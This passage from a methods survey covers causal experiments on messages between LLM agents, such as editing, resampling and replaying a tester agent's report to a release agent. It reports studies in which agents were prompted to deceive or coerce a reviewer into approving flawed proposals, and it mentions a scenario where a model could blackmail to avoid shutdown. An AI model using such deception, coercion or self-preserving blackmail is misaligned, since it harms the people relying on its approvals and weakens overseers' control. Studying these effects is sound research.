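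In another experiment, they left the text with the peer and described the peer as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. All six descriptions had the same number of tokens. Changing the record from poor to strong shifted the preference by 0.56 logits on Qwen, 0.88 on Llama and 1.91 on Gemma, whereas changing the status shifted it by 0.08, 0.01 and 0.79. In all three models, a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description.

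*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) studied a related effect within a single model. Earlier work, including *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), had shown that models often fail to correct errors in their own text even when they have the knowledge to. Chen, Su and colleagues planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In the other conditions, they added an exact copy of the claim under a different role (the tag that marks where text in a chat comes from). The copy appeared as a user message, as tool output, or in a system message marked as memory.

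On arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected the claim in 16.7% of cases when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning. The rate was 43.3% with a copy from the user or a tool, and 70.0% with a copy in memory. Llama-3.3-70B's rate rose from 0% to 86.7% with the memory copy, but only to 3.3% with the tool copy. At least one external role produced a significant increase in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and subject. Each combination had 30 problems, chosen because the model did not correct the error unprompted. The increases are therefore probably larger than they would be on ordinary problems.

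The relabelled conditions contain the claim twice, because the original stays in place. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a control with the second copy inside the model's own reasoning, and the rejection rate rose only to 23.3%. Setting the copy apart from the surrounding text also raised the rate, to 40.0% when the copy was wrapped in meaningless tags with no special role. A system message with a nonsense tag instead of the memory tag raised it to only 30.0%, so the word "memory" seems to matter more than the system role. An experimenter who moves a claim from one role to another should therefore keep the punctuation, tags and number of copies the same where possible.

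The choice of outcome also affects whether the experiment detects an effect. The relabelling raised Qwen2.5-72B's explicit rejections by 53 points, but its rate of correct final answers did not differ significantly, at 76.7% without the external copy and 80.0% with the memory copy. The model had often corrected the error without saying so. For the release agent, this is a reason to record what it writes about the tester's doubt as well as whether it ships.

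Relabelling can also fail to change the prompt. Gemma-3-12B has no separate role for tool outputs, so the tool condition was effectively the same as the baseline and showed no change. Chen and colleagues rightly treated this result as not applicable rather than as evidence that the model ignores the source. Before interpreting a null result, the experimenter should check the exact prompt the receiver got.

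An experimenter can't assume that the effect of a label in one task will carry over to another. The debate results fit the idea that models give more weight to their own words than to other people's, and so does another result from Chen and colleagues. On problems it had solved correctly, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim 83.3% of the time when the claim appeared in its own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside. But one sentence telling the model to trust its memory without checking raised adoption from memory to 70%. In the game experiments, Qwen 2.5 7B responded more to the partner's words under the partner's name (12.94 points) than under its own (4.38). These results don't contradict one another, because the studies measure different outcomes.

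### The case for hand edits

None of the four main studies in this section lists, among its methods or main results, a measurement of how plausible the edited text was for the sender. Their checks concern experimental control. For instance, Chen and colleagues compared digital fingerprints of the planted claim and its copy to confirm that the wording was identical. This check does not establish that the model would ever have written 5 × 16 = 96 at that point.

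The label swap by Batra and colleagues comes closest to guaranteeing a plausible message. Their three agents are copies of one model, and each answers the question independently before the first exchange. If they start from the same prompt, the receiver could also have written a peer's first response. Most hand edits lack this guarantee, and a receiver may react to the implausibility of an edited message.

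Whether the sender could have written the message matters less when the experimenter wants the response to one specified text, and hand edits are often the best choice then. They allow exact control. In relabelling, for example, any consistent difference must come from the label and its formatting. Hand edits also need no calls to the sender. The replay in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* covered seven conditions and 268,800 scored decisions, and each decision required the receiver to generate only one token.

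The other advantage is repeatability, because another laboratory can give the same typed sentence to any receiver, even after the sender's provider has withdrawn the model. The receiver's behaviour can still drift. When Chen and colleagues repeated two of their conditions on Qwen2.5-72B in a later batch, at temperature 0, the baseline rate rose from 16.7% to 30.0% and the memory rate from 70.0% to 80.0%. The difference between the two conditions changed much less, from 53.3 points to 50.0. The edited and unedited versions should therefore run in the same batch, even if the edited text never changes.

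## Having a model make the smallest possible edit

The sentence of doubt that the experimenter typed into the tester's report stood out because it didn't match the tester's style. A language model can blend in a change more smoothly, and can do so for thousands of messages. The experimenter asks the model to change only the target feature, hoping that a message that differs from a real one by only a few words will still pass for real.

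### The procedure

Suppose the tester's logged report has four lines, and its log again shows no failures and no retries:

> unit 212 passed 0 failed
>
> payments 38 passed 0 failed
>
> all tests pass
>
> ready to release

To get a minimal edit that expresses doubt, the experimenter can follow these steps.

1. State the target feature precisely enough for two readers to agree on whether a text has it. "The report says the results may be unreliable" is better than "the report is less confident".
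2. Give an editing model the report, the definition and a list of facts to preserve (here, the counts), and ask it to change as few words as possible.
3. Generate several candidates, because single attempts often fail.
4. Check that each candidate has the target feature. Whoever judges this, a person or a model, should not see the original report or the editing request.
5. Check that the other facts have not changed. Compare every number, name and recommendation with the logged report, and any new claim with the sender's log.
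6. Rank the remaining candidates by edit distance and keep the one closest to the original.

Edit distance usually means Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Changing "all tests pass" to "some tests may fail" takes two word substitutions and the insertion of "may", so the distance counted in words is 3.

Published scores use different formulas, so a claim that edits were "90% similar" means little without the formula. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) divides the distance by the number of words in the original, which gives 3/16, or 0.19, for the tester's report. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) divides by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1, so a higher score means a smaller edit.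 Counted in words, the tester's report scores 0.82. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) counts edits in tokens, while *iFlip* (2026) compares sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text means.

### Origins in explaining classifiers

Researchers developed these methods to test and explain text classifiers. For *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2 on pairs of similar sentences to produce variations on a new one. The user can specify the type of change with a code such as "negation" or "insert", and mark where it should go. The system can change "It is great for kids" to "It is not great for kids", for example. To remove nonsense, Wu and colleagues dropped any variation whose log-probability under GPT-2 was more than 10 points below the original's. Crowd workers judged that native speakers had probably written 76%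 to 86% of the variations, depending on the dataset.

Sounding like a native speaker is a much weaker standard than sounding like the tester. Wu and colleagues also consider it a strength that their codes produce changes an ordinary language model would be unlikely to sample. Such changes help show where a classifier fails, but an experimenter editing messages wants to avoid them.

MiCE looks for a small edit that changes a classifier's decision. It masks the words that most influence the decision, has a second model fill the gaps with text that suits the opposite label, and searches for the smallest amount of masking that flips the decision. On three tasks, Ross and colleagues changed 91.5% to 100% of the decisions, with an average edit distance of 17% to 33% of the original's length. The edited texts were about as predictable to a language model as the originals.

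An experimenter studying a receiver should choose the edit before the receiver reads any candidate. MiCE searches until the classifier changes its decision, but if the editor keeps rewriting the report until the release agent holds the release, the experiment will show an effect whether or not doubt matters. A valid minimal edit of a message only has to change the target feature, unlike a "valid" counterfactual in work on classifiers, which has to change the model's output.

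### How well models follow the instruction

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven language models to edit inputs so that the models' own predictions would change. In one task, a model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000, then altered those details to get the opposite prediction. The datasets contained every combination of the features, so the researchers could find the smallest change that would have reversed the prediction.

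Without an instruction to keep the change small, the models nearly always reversed their predictions but changed the input much more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but its edits on house prices overshot the smallest sufficient change by an average of 42% of the dataset's full range. When it had to make a house expensive, it chose the largest possible house in 46% of cases. With an instruction to make the smallest change, the average success rate on the income task fell from 97.1% to 36.3%. Across all models and tasks, only 14.9% of the edits were the smallest that would have worked.

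These models date from 2025 or earlier, and they had to predict their own decisions, which an editor adding doubt to a report doesn't have to do. Their success rates may therefore not carry over to messages, but the same conflict can arise. An editor told to change little may write "nearly all tests pass", which barely expresses doubt, while one without that instruction may add a paragraph of caveats.

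Mayne and colleagues could list every possible edit to their tables and find the smallest, but a message has too many possible rewrites to list. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* therefore doesn't claim that its edits are the smallest possible. In practice, a minimal edit is the smallest acceptable one among the candidates the experimenter generated.

### Which model should do the editing

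The tester can edit its own report. It has the log and its original instructions, so it can identify which doubts fit the evidence, and it will probably keep its terse format. But the request to edit is now part of its context. If L is the logged report and r the request, the new text is drawn from p(m | c, L, r), not from p(m | c). The tester may exaggerate the doubt because it was asked to express doubt, add a note that it has revised the report, or invent a retry to justify the change.

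Another copy of the same model, without the tester's context, has the same general habits of wording, but it lacks the instructions that made the tester terse, so it may write full, polite sentences. It also can't check a new claim against the log. A different model has both problems and adds its own vocabulary and formatting.

Models asked to edit a text also make changes that nobody requested. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score the quality of a text. They added spelling mistakes to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make the reviews begin with a consonant and change nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which makes it look as if starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

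Their remedy is to rewrite twice. When GPT-4o rewrote the review a second time so that it began with a vowel again, the spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, no effect. Across all the reviews, the single-rewrite estimate became more biased as the researchers added more spelling mistakes, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

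The editor rewrites the tester's logged report L to express doubt, producing D, then removes the doubt from D, producing L′. The experimenter measures g(D) − g(L′) instead of g(D) − g(L). As an invented example, suppose that, averaged over many reports, the release agent ships 90% of the time after L, 50% after D and 80% after L′. The estimated effect of doubt is then −30 points instead of −40. The gap between L and L′ suggests that the other 10 points came from changes the editor wasn't asked to make.

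The correction assumes that unrequested changes are equally likely in both directions, and that their effect on the receiver adds to the target feature's effect without interacting with it. An editor that lengthens reports when it adds doubt and shortens them when it removes doubt violates the first assumption. Even if both assumptions hold, D and L′ are both in the editor's style, so double rewriting makes the comparison fairer without making either text more like something the tester would write.

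### Edits that repair a failed run

Two recent systems use model-written edits to find and fix agents' mistakes. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) starts with a failed run by a single agent, logged as a sequence of steps such as reasoning and tool calls. For each step except the last, a model proposes three lightly edited corrections. The system replaces the original step with a correction, works out what would follow, and checks whether the task now succeeds. The step gets a causal responsibility score of 1 if at least one correction makes the task succeed, and 0 otherwise.

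From the successful corrections, CausalFlow keeps the one with the highest minimality score:

minimality = (k / N) × (1 − d / 2N)

Here k is the number of positions at which the two texts have the same token, N is the length of the longer text, and d is the difference between their lengths. Identical texts score 1. Because the formula compares tokens position by position, it handles insertions badly. If an editor puts the word "provisional" at the start of the tester's report, every other word shifts by one position. If each word is one token, no positions match and the score is 0, although the edit distance is only 1.

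When several corrections of a step worked, this score and ordinary edit distance picked the same one 96% of the time on arithmetic problems but only 58% on each of two web-browsing benchmarks. Embedding similarity was even less useful for telling large edits from small ones, since the proposals' average similarity was between 0.90 and 0.97 on all four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Repaired | Average minimality | How the system checked the outcome |
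|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 330 | 173 (52.4%) | 0.87 | A model predicted it |
| MBPP (Python programming) | 488 | 201 (41.2%) | 0.82 | It ran the code |
| SealQA Hard (web questions) | 146 | 32 (21.9%) | 0.79 | A model predicted it |
| MedBrowseComp (medical web questions) | 335 | 149 (44.5%) | 0.84 | A model predicted it |

The overall repair rate of 42.7% is less reliable than it looks. On three benchmarks, it depends on a model's prediction of how the run would have ended. For MBPP, Bonagiri and colleagues report 523 passes and 488 failures, which total 1,011, but only 947 problems. None of the methods they compare with CausalFlow reruns the agent unedited, so some of the failures might have gone away on a second attempt.

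*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) edits messages between agents. In the main system it studies, an orchestrator writes plans and sends instructions to other agents, one of which browses the web. DoVer divides the log of a failed run into trials, each of which starts with a new plan. For each trial, a model suggests which step went wrong and rewrites either the plan or an instruction. DoVer then restores the saved state from just before that step, inserts the new text and lets the agents continue. It runs each edit three times.

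The edited runs succeeded 17.6% of the time on each of two sets of tasks from Who&When, 27.5% on easier tasks, and 49.0% on mathematics problems with a different agent framework. Ma and colleagues also found that any of several edits could make the same failed run succeed. A successful edit is therefore evidence that the edited step mattered, but not that it was the only cause of the failure.

Between 29% and 67% of the tests on the first three sets were inconclusive, often because the receiving agent didn't carry out the new instruction. In one case, DoVer told the web agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that. The real orchestrator might not have sent that message. But it had once told the web agent to click a control that didn't exist, so a flaw in an instruction doesn't necessarily mean the orchestrator wouldn't have written it.

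The choice of editor affected these results. GPT-4o powered the agents and wrote the edits. When the smaller Qwen3-8B wrote the edits for one of the Who&When sets, the success rate fell from 17.6% to 11.3%. Ma and colleagues compared the editors by success rate, which doesn't measure how closely each one's edits resemble the orchestrator's own messages.

CausalFlow and DoVer select edits that make the task succeed, but such an edit can be very different from what the sender would write. Suppose the new release fails because of a rounding error in refunds that no test covers. The line "refund rounding error, hold release" is short and would have prevented the failure, but nothing in the tester's log points to the error, so the tester had no reason to write it.

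An editor that knows how the run ended can easily introduce hindsight into its edits. CausalFlow's editing prompt includes the correct answer and an instruction not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues removed the answer, the share of proposed repairs that worked fell from 62.6% to 41.4% on SealQA Hard and from 64.7% to 58.7% on MedBrowseComp, but did not fall on the other two benchmarks. Some repairs therefore seem to depend on information the agent didn't have, at least on web questions.

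*Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, adds information from a successful reply to a failed one, then continues the conversation. As a control, it also lengthens the failed reply without adding the missing information. Expressing doubt often makes a report longer too, so the experimenter could test a version of the tester's report with extra words but no doubt.

### A small edit can make an unlikely message

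Here are two ways to add doubt to the tester's report. Both leave the first two lines, with the counts, as they were.

| | Small edit | Longer rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Third line | some tests may fail | no failures this run, flaky tests not ruled out |
| Fourth line | ready to release | rerun before release |
| Edit distance in words | 3 | 10 |
| Distance divided by original length | 0.19 | 0.63 |

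The small edit would rank first by edit distance. But the edited report lists no failures, then says that some tests may fail, and still recommends the release. The longer rewrite is consistent with the counts, contains no invented retry or failure, and has a conclusion that follows from the doubt.

The small edit can be the less likely message because, in the product formula for p(m | c), changing the third line also changes the probability of the fourth, even if the fourth line's words stay the same. Suppose that, after the two lines of counts, the tester would write each version of the third line once in 10,000 reports. After "some tests may fail", it would continue with "ready to release" once in 1,000 reports. After the longer line, it would continue with "rerun before release" 40% of the time. With these invented figures, the small edit has a probability of 1 in 10 million and the longer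 rewrite 1 in 25,000, so the longer rewrite is 400 times as likely.

Published examples have the same problem. Reber and colleagues show GPT-4o turning a negative film review into a positive one by replacing "worst" with "best". The reviewer now calls it the best movie but still says they gave it a 2 instead of a 1 out of kindness. In the example that opens the MiCE paper, the writer of a letter hopes Ann will "be here in two weeks" and promises to meet her at the train station. After the edit, the writer promises to meet Ann at her own home but still expects her to travel to them. Ross and colleagues describe this edit as minimal and fluent. Their fluency measure averages over all the words in a text, so a contradiction in one place may hardly affect it.

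The longer rewrite has a drawback too, because it changes the recommendation from releasing to rerunning the tests, and the release agent may respond to that change instead of the doubt. It comes closer to measuring the natural effect described earlier, which includes the other changes that usually accompany doubt. The small edit is meant to measure the isolated effect, but it introduces a contradiction into the message.

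Sometimes the experimenter can avoid the choice by deleting "ready to release" from both the edited and unedited reports. The comparison then no longer involves the recommendation, although the counts may still seem inconsistent with the doubt. If deletion doesn't remove the contradiction, the experimenter should reject the candidate before ranking by edit distance, because even a message with few changed words may not be one the sender could plausibly have written.

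## Drawing a new message from the sender

An edited report can contradict itself or use words the tester never uses. An experimenter can avoid both problems by having the tester write the replacement, but then has less control over what else the new report contains.

### Plain resampling

For plain resampling, the experimenter restores the tester's full context, keeps the model and sampling settings of the original run, and has the tester write the report again. The release agent then reads the new report in place of the logged one. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing an agent's results to its individual steps, describes C3, a version for teams of agents. C3 fixes the conversation up to one agent's turn, samples other messages the agent could have sent, and measures how well the team then does. Shah likewise resamples a step from the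 agent's own distribution.

The new reports are on-distribution by construction if the context and settings match. Averaged over many draws, the release rate approaches the 88.8% calculated earlier. But plain resampling yields little evidence about doubt, because a batch of 100 reports contains only two doubtful ones on average, and about 13% of batches contain none.

### Keeping only the messages with the target feature

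To study doubt, the experimenter samples reports from the sender until one expresses doubt, and discards the rest. Macar and colleagues did this with sentences of reasoning when they compared sampled sentences with inserted ones. They sampled a batch of continuations from the model at a chosen point and kept those whose embeddings were close to the meaning they wanted.

Filtering leaves the relative probabilities of the accepted messages unchanged. For any doubtful report m,

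p(m | c, doubt) = p(m | c) / 0.02

A doubtful report that was twice as likely as another before filtering is still twice as likely afterwards, but only if the experimenter takes accepted reports in the order they arrive. Choosing the most strongly worded of ten accepted reports would overstate how doubtful the tester usually is.

If 2% of draws produce a doubtful report, one accepted report takes 1/0.02 = 50 draws on average. The number of draws needed varies a lot. The chance of at least one doubtful report in n draws is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which first reaches 95% at n = 149. Forty accepted reports take about 2,000 draws on average. The release agent doesn't have to read the rejected reports, so most of the computation goes to running the sender. Macar and colleagues name the amount of computation required as the main limitation of their approach.

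Experimenters can draw messages from many runs instead of one. In a study of how a model screens résumés, Macar and colleagues generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each version of a résumé, restarted the model once from each sentence, and grouped similar sentences to estimate their average effects. Doing the same with messages makes the results depend less on any one test log. But most of the doubtful reports will come from logs that give the tester a reason for doubt, so the experimenter should compare each doubtful report with clean reports drawn from the same log.

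Filtering one message may not keep a feature out of a longer exchange. If a clean report replaces the tester's doubtful one, the tester may still express the doubt in its next message. Working with reasoning text, Macar and colleagues resampled again whenever the removed content reappeared, and counted the rounds needed. In a scenario where a model could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, statements of self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds. An experimenter who does the same with the tester's later messages measures the effect of a tester that never expresses doubt rather than the effect of one clean report.

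### Where to restart the sender

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and the receiver usually doesn't see it. If r is the tester's hidden reasoning, the probability of a report is an average over everything the tester might have thought first:

p(m | c) = Σ p(r | c) × p(m | c, r)

The experimenter can restart the tester before this reasoning, to get new reasoning and a new report, or after it, to get a new report from the logged reasoning. Suppose the tester raises a concern in its reasoning in 4% of runs, and expresses doubt in 45% of the reports from those runs and 0.2% of the reports from the rest. The overall rate of doubt is again 2%.

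If the logged reasoning raised no concern, restarting the sampling after it makes reports that express doubt rarer, so one accepted report takes 500 draws on average instead of 50. The accepted reports are also unusual, because the tester expresses doubt after concluding that nothing was wrong.

Restarting before the reasoning is the better default because it samples from all the reports the tester could have written given its log and instructions. Restarting after it is suitable for studying only how the tester words a conclusion it has already reached. If the provider of a hosted model doesn't return the reasoning text, only the earlier restart is possible. If the tester takes further turns after the substitution, its context should contain the reasoning that produced the new report, not the reasoning behind the logged one.

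The experimenter can also restart partway through the report. If they keep the two opening lines of test counts and redraw everything after them, differences in the counts can't explain the effect. The new text is a draw from p(rest | c, opening lines), so the results apply to reports that begin with those lines.

### Errors in the filter

Even a fairly accurate classifier can accept many wrong messages when the target feature is rare. Suppose 2% of the sender's reports express doubt, and the classifier accepts 90% of those but also wrongly accepts 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 draws, it accepts 180 of the 200 reports that express doubt and 98 of the 9,800 that don't, so about 35% of the accepted reports express no doubt.

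If these mistakes are unrelated to how the release agent responds, the agent ships after about 51% of the accepted reports instead of 30%, and the estimated effect of doubt shrinks from −60 points to about −39. Here the experimenter can fix the problem by reading only the 278 accepted reports instead of all 10,000.

Reading the accepted reports doesn't recover the 20 that the classifier missed. If these are mostly mild expressions of doubt, the experiment measures only the effect of strong doubt. The experimenter should therefore also read a sample of the rejected reports, including some that the classifier nearly accepted. Embedding similarity may also fail to separate opposite claims, such as "the payment tests are reliable" and "the payment tests are unreliable", because they share most of their words.

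### Features that come with the target feature

Even with a perfect classifier, the 60-point fall is the natural effect described earlier, which includes the effect of everything else that differs between doubtful and clean reports.

Suppose that 80% of doubtful reports also recommend rerunning the tests, and that the release agent ships 20% of the time after reading one of these. It ships 70% of the time after the other doubtful reports, which gives the overall 30%:

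0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.30

If no clean report recommends a rerun, the experimenter can match on this property by comparing the clean reports with only the doubtful reports that don't recommend one. The effect is then 70% − 90% = −20 points, a third of the original 60-point fall. Matching also requires more draws, since only one in 250 (0.4%) is now a usable doubtful report.

The other doubtful reports have no clean counterparts, so this is another case of missing overlap. The −20 points apply only to doubt expressed without a recommendation, and even this figure may reflect differences in length or evidence. Matching on more properties leaves fewer usable reports, and it can't balance properties that nobody recorded.

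Comparisons of whole messages have the same limit. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), a study of safety in teams of agents, compares what an agent does after receiving the real upstream message, no message, or a neutral message in the same format. The paper cautions that these comparisons measure the effect of delivering a message, not the separate effects of the features of its meaning.

### Prompting the sender differently

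When the target feature is too rare to find by sampling, the experimenter can instruct the sender to produce it. Smith, Guo and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026). In three of their five environments, one agent asked another to approve a proposal that had grounds for rejection, such as code with a security flaw. The researchers prompted the first agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the approval rate with the rate in runs without such a prompt.

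The paper reports two estimates, Q1 and Q2. Q2 is the effect of assigning the prompt, estimated from every run, whether or not the agent followed the instruction. Q1 is the difference in approval when the prompted agent attempted the assigned technique and broke none of the rules in its prompt, such as the ban on lying while persuading.

Smith and colleagues assigned the prompt themselves, so prompted and unprompted runs should not otherwise differ systematically, and Q2 can be interpreted causally. Assigning the prompt does not rule out such differences in Q1, which selects runs by what the agent did after receiving the prompt. Q1 keeps 91% of the unprompted runs but only 37% of the persuasion runs, 58% of the deception runs and 20% of the coercion runs. If, for instance, agents attempt coercion mainly when approval is easier to obtain, Q1 will overstate how effective coercion is.

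To avoid this selection, they also treat assignment as an instrument, a variable that changes whether an attempt occurs but affects the outcome only through the attempt. They divide the effect of the prompt by the increase in attempts. For persuasion, the prompt raised approval by 19.0 percentage points and the share of runs with an attempt by 93.1 points, so the effect of an attempt is 19.0 / 0.931 = 20.4 points. This is the complier average causal effect, which applies to runs in which the agent makes an attempt only if prompted.

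| Technique | Effect of the prompt on approval (all runs) | Increase in attempts | Effect of an attempt, with assignment as instrument | Q1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | +19.0 points | 93.1 points | +20.4 points | +18.0 points |
| Deception | +31.4 points | 75.3 points | +41.7 points | +34.3 points |
| Coercion | +5.9 points | 61.6 points | +9.5 points | +13.1 points |

The division relies on two assumptions. The first, monotonicity, is that the prompt never stops an agent from making an attempt it would otherwise have made. This can't be tested directly, but attempts were rare in unprompted runs, at 5.2% for persuasion, 3.5% for deception and none for coercion.

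The second assumption, the exclusion restriction, is that the prompt changes the decision only through the attempt. This doesn't hold cleanly here, because even when the prompted agent made no attempt, approval was 18 points above the unprompted rate for deception and 6 points above it for coercion. The excess is probably partly because prompted runs continued after a rejection, while unprompted runs ended at the first decision. Allowing for it lowers the estimated effect of an attempt to about 36 points for deception and 6 points for coercion.

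The result also depends on what counts as an attempt at deception. Counting every false claim gives 41.7 points, but counting only those the agent later acknowledged gives 48.0.

Prompting doesn't remove the problem of bundled features either. Although the persuasion prompt forbade fabrication, 57% of the persuasion runs contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% of the unprompted runs. Smith and colleagues therefore interpret their persuasion result under Q2 as the effect of telling an agent to persuade, not the effect of honest persuasion.

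A message from a prompted sender is drawn from p(m | c′), where c′ is the context changed by the new prompt. It is the right message for predicting what would happen if somebody deployed the tester with that prompt. The results may not apply when the original tester expresses doubt without being prompted to.

Suppose 60% of the prompted tester's reports express doubt without recommending a rerun, and another 20% express doubt and recommend one. If the release agent treats each kind as before, it ships after 57.5% of the prompted doubtful reports, compared with 30% of the spontaneous ones. The rate is higher because most of the prompted doubtful reports don't recommend a rerun, and doubt without that recommendation has less effect on the release agent.

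An experimenter with access to the model's probabilities can correct for this by weighting each prompted report by p(m | c) / p(m | c′). The weights are 0.004/0.60 = 0.0067 for doubt alone and 0.016/0.20 = 0.08 for doubt with a recommendation, and the weighted release rate is 30% again. If the tester reasons before it writes, the weights have to use the joint probability of the reasoning and the report. The weights also vary more as texts get longer, and eventually a few reports can determine the whole estimate.

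### Changing what the sender knows

The experimenter can also keep the instructions the same and change a fact in the sender's context, as in the paired cases from *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* described earlier. In the simplest task, two agents each held part of a chain of two to four lookup facts. The answer depended on both parts, so changing one of the sender's facts changed the correct answer.

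The receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases, and in 72.9% it gave the answer that the new fact implied. The second figure is useful because the researchers could specify in advance which answer the new message should produce. A message from an unrelated case, by contrast, may simply mislead the receiver. On a set of science questions, messages from the wrong question lowered the receiver's accuracy to 46.8%, from 72.6% with no message.

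These messages were continuous vectors, and the researchers trained the communication module partly on pairs in which the sender's facts differed. That training partly explains the strong response. Ordinary agents that exchange text may respond less reliably, but the same design works for them.

If the experimenter adds a retry to the tester's log, the new report is drawn from p(m | c′), where c′ contains the altered log. If the release agent can also see the original build log, the new report will contradict that log. This conflict couldn't arise in the vector experiments because the two agents' contexts didn't overlap.

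The restart must come before the hidden reasoning, because the old reasoning contains information from the old facts. Macar and colleagues showed this with multiple-choice questions. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint, but that never mentioned the hint, and moved it into a prompt without the hint. The more of the reasoning they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Similarly, a tester that reasoned from a clean log may write a clean report even after the log has changed.

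When all the new reports are included, this experiment measures the effect of the evidence. Suppose 60% of reports from the altered log express doubt, and the release agent ships after 25% of these and 88% of the others. Its overall release rate is then 50.2%, down 38.6 percentage points from 88.8%.

The altered log is not a valid instrument for doubt. The new reports may mention the retry as well as express doubt, so the log affects the release decision by more than one route, which violates the exclusion restriction. The effect of doubt therefore can't be estimated by dividing 38.6 by the 58-point increase in doubtful reports, which gives about −67 points.

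### Replaying the sender's random choices

After a change of context, a new draw may differ from the logged report partly by chance. Gumbel-max replay, which Ravfogel and colleagues use for strict counterfactuals, is meant to remove this variation. It adds noise from a Gumbel distribution to the tokens' scores, which gives each token exactly its usual probability. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) applies the method to agents' actions to examine what an agent would have done if the user had worded a request differently.

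To replay the tester's report, the experimenter follows these steps.

1. For each position in the logged report, compute every token's score from the original context and the preceding words.
2. Draw noise at random from the values under which the tester would have chosen the logged token. Many values qualify, so repeating this step gives different noise.
3. Change the context, for example by adding a retry to the log.
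4. Generate the report again, adding the saved noise for each position to the new scores. Use fresh noise if the new report runs longer than the old one.

In this example, a sender chooses one of three options. The options have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the original context, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 in the changed context. The sender originally chose the first option.

The calculation is easier if we treat the choice as a race and give each option a finishing time e⁻ᵗ, where t is the option's total (its score plus its noise). The option with the highest total wins, so the winner has the earliest time. Each finishing time has an exponential distribution whose rate is the option's probability. The winner's time W has rate 1 whichever option wins, because the winning total is independent of which option wins. *TACC* (2026), a paper on counterfactuals for discrete outcomes, sets out this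 standard independence result.

Since the first option won, the second finished at W + A and the third at W + B, where A and B are exponential with rates 0.3 and 0.1. The change of context multiplies each time by the old probability divided by the new one:

first: 2W; second: (W + A) / 2; third: W + B

The first option still wins if A > 3W and B > W. For a given W, the probability of this is e^(−0.9W) × e^(−0.1W) = e^(−W), which averages 0.50 over W. The third option wins if B < W and A > W + 2B, which has probability 0.04. That leaves 0.46 for the second option. A fresh draw in the new context would instead choose the three options with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.

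So replay is biased towards what the sender originally wrote, and repeated replays of one logged report are not a fair sample from the changed context. The bias disappears when averaged across many original runs. If the sender had chosen the second option, replay would always keep it. If it had chosen the third, replay would keep it with probability 0.77 and otherwise move to the second. Weighting the three cases by their original probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives the changed context's probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.

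*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos et al., 2026) uses replay to produce improved versions of student essays that stay close to the originals. It multiplies the saved noise by an adjustable number β, and a higher value keeps the new text closer to the old. A message experiment should leave β at 1, since any other value has the same average effect as changing the temperature. The paper also recovers the noise with a simpler method that skips one calculation but doesn't reproduce the exact distribution. In the example above, that method would keep the first option with probability 0.55 instead of 0.50.

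On one of McNichols and colleagues' two sets of essays, their system scored 0.477 for similarity to the original, where 1 means identical, and the best of three other methods scored 0.330. On the other set, a method that finds and replaces key words stayed closer to the original (0.498 against 0.391) but was much worse at reaching the requested grade. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of replay, because they also trained their model on the grading task and put the original essay in its prompt. Replay is better justified for the tester's report, which the model wrote, than for an essay written by a student.

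Replay needs the sender's token scores, which many hosted models don't supply in full. It also matches noise to token positions regardless of meaning. If the changed log leads the tester to insert one extra word early in the report, the noise that favoured "release" at position 12 still applies at position 12, where the tester may now be writing something else.

### Why the data cannot confirm a replay

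Replay depends on an assumption about how the same randomness would have acted in another context. Two methods of turning random numbers into tokens can give identical probabilities for fresh draws but produce different replays.

For example, a program can lay the options end to end along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability, then pick a random point and choose the option that contains it. If the first option had a probability of 0.6 and was chosen originally, the point lay between 0 and 0.6. In the changed context, the first option covers 0 to 0.3 and the second covers 0.3 to 0.9, so replay gives each a probability of 0.50. Placing the third option before the second changes the result again.

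| Source of randomness after the change | First option | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved Gumbel noise | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Saved point on the line, options in the order 1, 2, 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Saved point on the line, options in the order 1, 3, 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Fresh randomness | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Ordinary runs cannot distinguish the first three rows, however many are collected, because each run shows what the sender wrote in one context, not what the same noise would have produced in another. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) gives an extreme example with two possible outputs. Two noise models fit the same output probabilities, but after the same observed run, one implies that the output would certainly have changed and the other that it certainly would not have.

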